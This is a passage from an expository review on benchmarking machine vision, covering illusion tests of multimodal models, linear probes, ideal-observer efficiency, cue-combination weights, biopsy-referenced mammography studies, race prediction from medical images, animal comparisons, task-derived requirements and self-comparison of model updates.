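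The data don't fully support these labels. The right answer to each question reverses when a picture is altered, so a model that couldn't tell the two versions apart would average at most 50% across them, whichever answer it preferred. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both averaged 48.1% on the illusions. Haiku's better score on altered illusions may only mean that it had no strong preference for either answer. GPT-5 averaged 74.4% on the controls, which lack the surrounding shapes, so it could often see the difference without them. Memory could explain why it failed when the shapes were present, but the shapes might also have made the comparison harder, so that GPT-5 fell back on a habit of answering "same".

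Another experiment suggests such a preference. The researchers told models to ignore prior knowledge and compare the targets carefully. On size illusions, GPT-5's accuracy rose by 64.0 points for altered pictures but fell by 84.3 points for classic ones. Sun and colleagues attribute the rise to visual ability that memory had suppressed. If so, GPT-5 should have kept most of its accuracy on the classic pictures, where careful looking also gives the right answer. Its average accuracy across the two types fell by about 10 points, which suggests that it mainly switched from answering "same" to answering "different".

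People also judged some of the pictures, which let the researchers find how strong an alteration had to be for viewers to notice it about 95% of the time. Many models still gave the answer for the original picture when the alteration was much stronger than that. Human vision differs in this respect, although people make the opposite mistake on the classic pictures and see equal circles as unequal, and whether a machine should share that mistake is a separate question.

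### Information that the answer does not use

Researchers can test an encoder's tokens without the language model by freezing the encoder and training a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to answer the question from the tokens. If the probe succeeds, the tokens contain the information needed to answer it.

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues used the internal activations of two small open models to train one probe to count line crossings and another to detect whether two circles overlapped.

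| Model | Task | Probe on the encoder's output | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | Line crossings | 99.5% | 33.1% |
| Phi-3.5 | Two circles | 99.8% | 73.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | Line crossings | 100% | 37.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | Two circles | 100% | 83.6% |

Probes trained on the output of the projection layer did equally well, so the information still reached the language model. A comparison of two versions of LLaVA-OneVision supports this. Both use the same type of encoder, but the one with the larger language model was much better at naming the circled letter.

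The title *Vision language models are blind* is therefore misleading for these two models and tasks, since the encoders' output contained the information that the answers got wrong. But the probe's success does not show that this information is easy for a general system to find. The probe had the large advantage of being trained on thousands of labelled examples of one question, while the model had to find the relevant numbers for a question it might never have been trained on.

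In other cases the encoder loses the detail. Zhan and colleagues showed Qwen3.8 fine stripes, then the same stripes with light and dark swapped. When more than two light-dark cycles fell within the area of one token, the encoder's final output was almost the same for both patterns, so no language model could recover the difference.

The same researchers found the other kind of failure when they placed 6 to 20 objects in a row ten tokens wide. A probe recovered the exact number every time. The language model was right in 93% to 100% of cases with fewer objects than tokens, in 26.7% with one object per token, and never with more objects than tokens. Enlarging a picture can help with both problems, because it spreads the same detail over more tokens.

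Researchers can also bypass the encoder by describing the picture in text. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) consists of puzzles made of coloured grids, whose rule the solver has to discover. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell reports that no multimodal model of the time did well on images of these grids, but models did much better when each colour was given as a number. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the text version. The text had already divided the grid into cells, so perception was a bigger obstacle than working out the rule for those puzzles.

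### Does it matter if a child does better?

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues expect models that fail such tests to have trouble with real tasks that need the same skills, such as reading a street map or sheet music, or counting objects in a crowded scene. Chen and colleagues make the broader claim that these skills are the foundation of later abilities, because people acquire them before language.

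The neuropsychological study reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. The models it tested recognised objects as well as people do but failed to compare simple lines, so a visual system evidently doesn't need the "basic" skills to have the "complex" one. People learn to make such comparisons by finding their way around the visible world, whereas models learn largely from captioned pictures, and few captions mention which of two lines is longer. A user who needs that comparison can make it with a short program.

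Calling a skill basic because children learn it first is what Mitchell calls an anthropomorphic assumption. If a six-year-old can't follow a line with their eyes, a doctor has reason to expect other difficulties. When a model fails a line-following test, we have reason to expect the same only if the test also predicts how models perform on other tasks, which psychologists call construct validity.

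Zhan and colleagues ran the same models on many other tests, so their results allow a rough check. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained with the full method, compared with the original pictures.

| Test | Kimi-K3 | Qwen3.8 | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek-V4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision | 25.7 | 30.6 | 27.8 | 25.9 |
| CharXiv (reasoning about scientific charts) | 4.9 | 6.7 | 5.5 | 8.3 |
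| ChartMuseum (charts) | 6.1 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| ERQA (questions about a robot's surroundings) | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| RealWorldQA (real-world scenes) | 1.9 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 2.0 |

The large improvement on elementary puzzles came with a modest improvement on charts and robot tasks and almost none on real-world scenes. The weakness therefore seems to matter when an answer depends on fine lines or exact positions, and much less when a model mainly has to recognise what is in view. The models had less room to improve on real-world scenes, where they already scored 83% to 88%, but they also started above 80% on most of the chart tests.

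Even if these failures rarely affect a particular use, they also matter because the model's other abilities make them hard to anticipate. Someone who sees a model summarise a complicated table will naturally assume that it can count the rows, and may not check.

A developer can find out whether a model suits a given use by testing it on that use. A travel app, for instance, needs a model that can read metro maps. BabyVision includes some metro maps, on which adults scored 91.7% and Gemini 3 Pro 58.3%.

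## References other than human observers

Adults' scores on BabyVision's metro maps show that people can read them, but not how well any observer could possibly read them or how well a travel app needs to. Researchers need a reference other than people to answer those questions. They can calculate the best possible score, look up what later happened to a patient, test other animals, work out what a task requires, or compare a model with itself.

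### The best possible observer

An ideal observer is a calculation that uses all the information in the stimulus and so achieves the best possible score. Reith and Wandell (2019), in *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity*, calculated one for detecting faint patterns in simulated camera images. Each pixel counted about 300 photons (particles of light), and the count varied randomly according to a known rule. From that rule and the exact pattern, they calculated the probability of each pixel's count with the pattern present and with it absent. Multiplying the probabilities across all pixels for each case shows which case is more likely, so the ideal observer needs no training.

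The share of correct answers is an awkward score for this task, because it depends on how readily an observer says "yes". Researchers therefore use detectability, written d′ ("d-prime"). They count hits, where the observer says "yes" and the pattern is there, and false alarms, where the observer says "yes" and it isn't. Then

d′ = *Z*(hit rate) − *Z*(false-alarm rate),

where *Z* converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A rate of 50% gives 0.

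| Observer (invented) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious person | 77.3% | 22.7% | 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5 |
| Person who says "yes" more readily | 89.4% | 40.1% | 1.25 + 0.25 = 1.5 |
| Ideal observer | 93.3% | 6.7% | 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 |

The two people detect the pattern equally well, although one reports it far more often. Efficiency is the squared ratio of an observer's d′ to the ideal observer's:

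efficiency = (1.5 / 3)² = 0.25, or 25%.

The ratio is squared because, when the noise in each pixel is independent, the ideal observer's d′ grows with the square root of the number of equally informative pixels. So an observer with 25% efficiency performs as well as an ideal observer given only a quarter of the pixels. *Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise* describes efficiency as the fraction of task-relevant information that an observer uses.

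Reith and Wandell trained the network ResNet-18 separately for each pattern and contrast, on 300,000 images each time. They defined sensitivity as the inverse of the contrast needed to reach a d′ of 1.5. The network's sensitivity was on average 2.9% below the ideal observer's for regular stripes and 5.9% below it for detecting one known picture of a face, a much simpler task than recognising people. For irregular textures, the ideal observer was about three times as sensitive as the network. If the ideal observer's d′ rises in proportion to contrast, it would reach about 4.5 where the network reached 1.5, which would make the network's efficiency about 11%.

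A comparison with people might have missed this weakness, since people may also be poor at detecting irregular textures. The ideal observer's performance shows that the images contained the information needed to detect them.

### People and networks against the same ideal

Zhu and Baldwin (2026), in *Identification of letters distorted by physiologically-inspired spatial scrambling*, gave people and networks the same task, identifying which of four letters was shown. They added noise until an observer got only 62% right, compared with 25% by chance. For letters in this kind of noise, the ideal strategy is template matching, which compares the image with a stored copy of each letter and picks the closest.

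The networks that the researchers designed and trained for the noisy letters did not differ significantly from the ideal observer. The researchers excluded two of the 20 participants as outliers before comparing people with the networks. The other 18 tolerated 51% as much noise as the networks did on average, and 29% as much as the best network.

Zhu and Baldwin call these percentages efficiencies, but they are ratios of noise levels, not of squared d′. If d′ falls in proportion to the noise, the squared ratios would be about 26% and 8%. Pelli and colleagues had measured an efficiency of 10% in a similar task. Zhu and Baldwin attribute the difference between the two results to their type of noise and their smaller set of letters, but some of it may come from their definition of efficiency.

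The researchers also scrambled the letters, which they had built from many small striped patches. In one condition they shifted whole patches at random, and in another they shifted the parts that made up each patch. They could not derive an ideal observer for either condition, so they used the trained networks instead. They also removed patches from the networks' images until the networks did only as well as people.

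| Degradation | Amount people tolerated, relative to the networks' average | Share of patches the networks needed to match people |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 51% | 4% |
| Whole patches shifted | 13% | about 4% |
| Parts of patches shifted | 9% | 18% |

By the first measure, people come closest to the networks when there is noise and do worst when the parts of patches move. By the second measure, they do best when the parts move. An efficiency therefore means little unless the researchers also state what they measured.

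### Why photographs have no known ideal

To calculate an ideal observer, researchers need the probability of every possible image given what is in the scene. One formula gives these probabilities for a faint pattern in known noise, but for a photograph of a dog they would have to account for every breed, pose, background and kind of light. Yuille and Kersten (2026) explain in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* that ideal observers have typically relied on simple models of how images arise because realistic ones were unavailable.

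This simplicity also makes it harder to interpret a person's low efficiency. The ideal observer usually does much better than people, partly because its calculation includes exactly how the experimenter made the images. Human vision is adapted to natural scenes, so people may be much more efficient outdoors than in the laboratory.

A trained network can serve as an approximate ideal observer, as it did for the scrambled letters. But it may not be close to the true limit on performance, because someone may later build a better network. Yuille and Kersten note that people outperform such networks on many tasks, which shows that those networks are poor approximations. Human performance therefore remains a useful check, since an observer that people outperform cannot be ideal.

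Researchers have derived ideal observers for natural images when the question was narrow enough. *Optimal speed estimation in natural image movies predicts human performance* describes one that estimates how fast a natural film clip is moving, given the limits of the eye's optics and light receptors. People needed somewhat larger differences than the ideal observer did to tell speeds apart, but their performance changed with speed in the same way. Lowering the ideal observer's efficiency by a single fixed amount was enough to predict the detailed pattern of human answers. The same adjustment correctly predicted that people would do about 30% better with simple moving stripes.

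*Rationality, perception, and the all-seeing eye* objects that the ideal-observer approach treats the environment as objective and measures people against whatever the scientist has specified. The objection has little force for speed, which has one true value, or for faint stripes. It is stronger for photographs, which often have several valid descriptions. If a photograph shows both a horse-cart and a minibus, someone must choose the question before a formula can find the best answer.

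### An ideal calculated from a model's own errors

Multimodal models allow another use of the ideal observer that doesn't require a formula for photographs. Suppose a picture and a sentence give slightly different lengths for the same object. If their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best estimate is a weighted average in which the more reliable source counts for more:

weight of the picture = (1/*σ*ₚ²) / (1/*σ*ₚ² + 1/*σ*ₛ²),

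where *σ*ₚ and *σ*ₛ are the typical errors when the model has only the picture or only the sentence. If these are 2 cm and 1 cm, the picture should get a weight of 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2. When the picture suggests 10 cm and the sentence says 12 cm, the ideal answer is then 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 12 = 11.6 cm.

People often come close to this rule when information from two senses conflicts. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports a test of six models. The researchers estimated each model's reliability from its errors with a single source, calculated the ideal weights and compared them with the weights the model used. All six gave the picture more weight when the ideal observer would have done so. But when the researchers removed a ruler from the picture, which made lengths harder to read, five models almost ignored the picture, giving it average weights between 0 and 0.07, while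 the ideal weights were between 0.02 and 0.20.

A model can score well on accuracy and still fail in this way. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) tested nine models on judging length, location, distance and duration. GPT-5 Mini was perfectly accurate with text but did not combine visual information efficiently. However, the ideal weights depend on the model's answers from each source alone, so a model that judges poorly from both can still weight them perfectly.

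### Biopsies instead of opinions

In medicine, the right answer can come from what happened to the patient rather than a doctor's reading of the image. A biopsy, in which a laboratory examines a tissue sample, can show whether a suspicious area on a mammogram (a breast X-ray) is cancer. Researchers can then score radiologists and networks against the same result.

Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, used such records to study which image features radiologists and networks rely on. Ten radiologists each examined mammograms from 720 screening exams and said whether each breast contained a cancer. The researchers left some exams clear and blurred others at one of eight strengths, chosen at random for each radiologist, and no radiologist saw the same exam twice. Five networks of the same design judged every exam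 at every strength, and the team repeated the analysis with a second design.

Blur removes fine detail, so an observer who relies on that detail should become less able to separate cancers from other cases. The result depended on the type of abnormality:

- Microcalcifications are tiny specks of calcium. Blur made both radiologists and networks worse at judging them, so the test could not show whether they used different features.
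- Soft-tissue lesions are larger abnormalities, such as masses. Blur made the networks worse but had almost no effect on radiologists, so the networks had relied on fine detail that radiologists did not need.

Makino and colleagues saw the difference between radiologists' and networks' responses to blur only when they analysed the two types separately. When they combined the types, the responses seemed much the same.

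Seven radiologists also marked up to three suspicious regions per image in 120 of the exams. For soft-tissue lesions, blurring everything outside these regions harmed the networks about as much as blurring the whole image. Much of the detail the networks used was therefore in places the radiologists had not marked as suspicious.

Networks trained on blurred images separated soft-tissue cancers from other cases about equally well with and without blur. The fine detail was therefore mostly unnecessary. The original networks failed largely because they had not been trained on blurred images, so their failure doesn't establish that they had found signs of cancer that doctors overlook. The evidence on soft-tissue lesions is also limited, because only about 30 of the cases were cancers.

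Measured outcomes can also be incomplete. Of the 1,440 breasts in the study, 62 had a cancer, 356 had a benign finding, and the other 1,022 had no biopsy. People decide who gets a biopsy partly by looking at the same images, so the reference still depends in part on human perception and may miss cancers that nobody suspected.

Raat and Evans (2023), in *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, reduced this problem by using later diagnoses. Some of their mammograms had looked normal but came from women who developed cancer two to three years later. Thirty-four radiologists judged these more accurately after the researchers filtered out the coarsest shading, so the radiologists' usual score was not the limit of what they could see. But the benefit appeared only at the weakest and second-strongest of four filter settings, and overall performance fell at the other two,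 so the finding needs repeating before clinics rely on it.

A network can also give a correct answer for a bad reason. Makino and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier, approved for use in Europe, that had learned to associate surgeons' ink marks with melanoma. Its false-positive rate rose by 40% in a test on outside data. Scoring a network only against biopsies would count a correct answer based on ink as a success.

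### What a network can read and a doctor can't

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient from a group than to one outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The networks reached 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, including those from hospitals not in their training data, and 0.81 on mammograms.

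The researchers report that experts often can't do this. They describe a widely held belief among radiologists that it is almost impossible, which is weaker evidence than a test of radiologists would be.

The team then looked for an explanation. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and each patient's recorded diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Combining age, sex, disease and body build gave about 0.65. Networks still did well on X-rays filtered so heavily that no anatomy was visible, and in most cases they did nearly as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. No single region or feature accounted for the result.

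Results from other medical data are mixed. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks trained on ultrasound films of the heart predicted age and sex accurately, but predicted race much less well and did not work reliably at other institutions. It concludes that the race predictions came from other characteristics that differed between the groups. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, found that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. So the problem isn't limited to images, and removing one suspicious feature from an X-ray is unlikely to solve it.

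These findings show that using human perception as the reference sets the ceiling for machine vision too low. An X-ray filtered until doctors see only grey still contains information that a network can use, and a test that treats the image as empty would miss this ability. The ability could be valuable if the information concerned a disease.

The other problem is that people can't tell when a model uses information they can't see in an image. Gichoya and colleagues cite earlier work in which chest X-ray models wrongly labelled Black patients and women as healthy more often than others. A network that can learn race doesn't necessarily use it for diagnosis, but a doctor can't rule this out by checking the model's answers against the X-ray. A hospital has to compare the model's errors across groups of patients, using their records and confirmed diagnoses.

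### Other animals and networks as a species

People and networks are only two kinds of visual system. If rats or fish share a feature of human vision, that feature doesn't depend on anything unique to people, and a network that has it may not be especially human-like.

Muratore, Alemi and Zoccolan (2025) used a convolutional network to measure how demanding rats' recognition tasks were in *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network*. The network's middle layers could account for rats' ability to tell objects apart despite changes in size, position and rotation. Rats also recognized objects that were partly hidden or reduced to outlines, which the network achieved only in its final layers. The rats relied on the same features of an object more consistently than the network did. Tolerance of such changes, and a stable way of dealing with them, are therefore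 not unique to humans or even to primates.

The layers rank how difficult the tasks were for that network, and a rat's brain may not go through the same steps. A network can still provide a common scale for comparing species. *A computationally informed comparison between the strategies of rodents and humans* (Schnell, Leemans and colleagues, 2023) used a network to help design the images and the task for its comparison of rats and people.

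Research on covert attention (attending to a place without moving the eyes) suggests that another apparently human trait is widespread. If a signal shows where a target will probably appear, people detect the target better there. A common explanation is that the brain has limited attention and directs it to the signalled place. In *Emergent human-like covert attention in feedforward convolutional neural networks*, Srivastava, Wang and Eckstein found the same kind of benefit in a network trained only to be accurate. The benefit was comparable to that of an ideal observer, which gains simply because the target is more likely to be there. Srivastava's thesis, *The Emergence of Human-like Covert Visual Attention in Convolutional Neural Networks*, compares the networks with ideal observers and with 18 people on each of three attention tasks.

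The network had no built-in limit on attention and no mechanism for directing it. Other researchers have reported similar effects in animals without a neocortex (the layered outer part of a mammal's brain), including archerfish and fruit flies. The benefit alone is therefore poor evidence that a network attends as people do, because any system that uses the signal well might show the same benefit.

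Monkeys are closer relatives, and researchers can record directly from their neurons, but there is little data. According to Lonnqvist and colleagues, the Brain-Score benchmark in 2021 relied on 88 neurons in one visual area and 168 in another, along with recordings from five electrode arrays. Networks with very different designs got similar scores, so the scores do little to show which design works like a primate brain.

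Behavioural tests on animals have a different weakness. Researchers can't explain a task to a rat, so they have to train it with rewards. Rats also see much less sharply than people. A rat that fails may not have learned the rule, or may not have seen the picture clearly.

If networks are a visual species in their own right, as Lonnqvist and colleagues propose, researchers can also turn criticisms of networks into questions about people. Critics say networks overfit, or learn their training images too narrowly. Lonnqvist and colleagues point out that people who practise a visual skill often improve only on the exact version they practised, which could also count as overfitting. Networks also allow experiments that would be impossible with animals, because a researcher can train the same network twice and change only the training images. But unlike an animal species, networks change with every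 new design, so a finding about the networks of 2021 may not hold for today's.

### Requirements from the task itself

An engineer often knows what a system has to achieve and can work out the required performance from that. Suppose a car needs *t* seconds to react to a pedestrian and then slows at a rate *a*. At speed *v*, it needs a distance of

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / (2*a*)

to stop. With half a second to react and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the distance is 23 metres at 50 km/h and 78 metres at 100 km/h. The camera must detect the pedestrian at least that far away, however far a human driver can see. If fog limits detection to 40 metres, the same formula gives a maximum speed of about 69 km/h. Hu and colleagues' human-derived threshold can't provide this, because it says how much fog the camera must tolerate and nothing about how fast the car may go.

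The task also determines which errors matter most. Yuille and Kersten describe a general method, Bayes decision theory, in which a loss function assigns a loss to every kind of error. The risk of a decision is the average of its possible losses, weighted by their probabilities. A system should choose the decision with the lowest risk, which may differ from the most probable answer. If the loss for missing a pedestrian is 99 times the loss for braking unnecessarily, a car should brake whenever the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 1%.

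Costs can also reverse a ranking based on accuracy. Suppose two systems each judge 1,000 road scenes, 100 of which contain a pedestrian.

| | System A (invented) | System B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed | 10 | 2 |
| False alarms | 5 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| Total cost, if a miss costs 50 and a false alarm 1 | 505 | 140 |

System A is more accurate, but system B is much safer. Nobody can say exactly how much worse a missed pedestrian is than a false alarm, but the choice hardly depends on the exact figure, because system B is better whenever a miss is more than about 4.4 times as bad.

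In closer cases, the result will depend on the choice of costs, which is a human judgement about acceptable harm. The stopping distance similarly doesn't determine how often the camera may fail at 78 metres. Task requirements also cover only situations that somebody thought of. They work well for a system with one job, but a multimodal model that answers questions about any picture has no single stopping distance or table of costs.

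### Comparing a model with itself

The simplest reference is a model's own earlier answers, which Hu and colleagues used for their second requirement. Self-comparison can also make a study of people and machines fairer. Makino and colleagues thought it impossible to give radiologists and networks identical conditions, so they compared each group's answers on blurred mammograms with its own answers on clear ones and looked at how the changes differed, rather than ranking the groups. Differences in general skill or equipment then matter less, because they affect a group's answers on both kinds of image. Some mismatches remain, since the researchers could retrain the networks, but not the radiologists, on blurred images.

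Engineers can use the same method to check an update. Suppose the old version of a model classifies 950 of 1,000 images correctly and the new one classifies 960. The new version may have corrected 30 errors and made 20 new ones. The totals show only the net improvement of ten, but a user who had learned when to trust the old version would encounter 20 unexpected failures.

However, a model's answers can be consistent but wrong, and a model that corrects its mistakes seems unstable. Engineers therefore also need some outside reference for at least a sample of the images.

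### Which reference suits which question

| Question | Suitable reference | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the available information does a system use? | Ideal observer | Researchers can calculate it only for simple images or narrow tasks |
| Does a multimodal model weight text and pictures sensibly? | Ideal weights from its own separate errors | Good weighting doesn't make either reading accurate |
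| Does a scan show cancer? | Biopsy or later diagnosis | Records may miss cancers that nobody suspected |
| Does a medical model treat groups of patients unequally? | Confirmed diagnoses, compared across groups | Requires reliable records for every group |
| Is a feature of human vision widespread? | Other animals, and networks as a further species | Eyes, training and motivation differ |
| Will a car detect a pedestrian in time? | Stopping distance and the cost of each error | People must decide how much risk is acceptable |
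| Has an alteration or update changed a model's answers? | The model's own earlier answers | Consistent mistakes go unnoticed |
| Does a model see a picture as people do? | People | Results depend on who takes part and how researchers test them |
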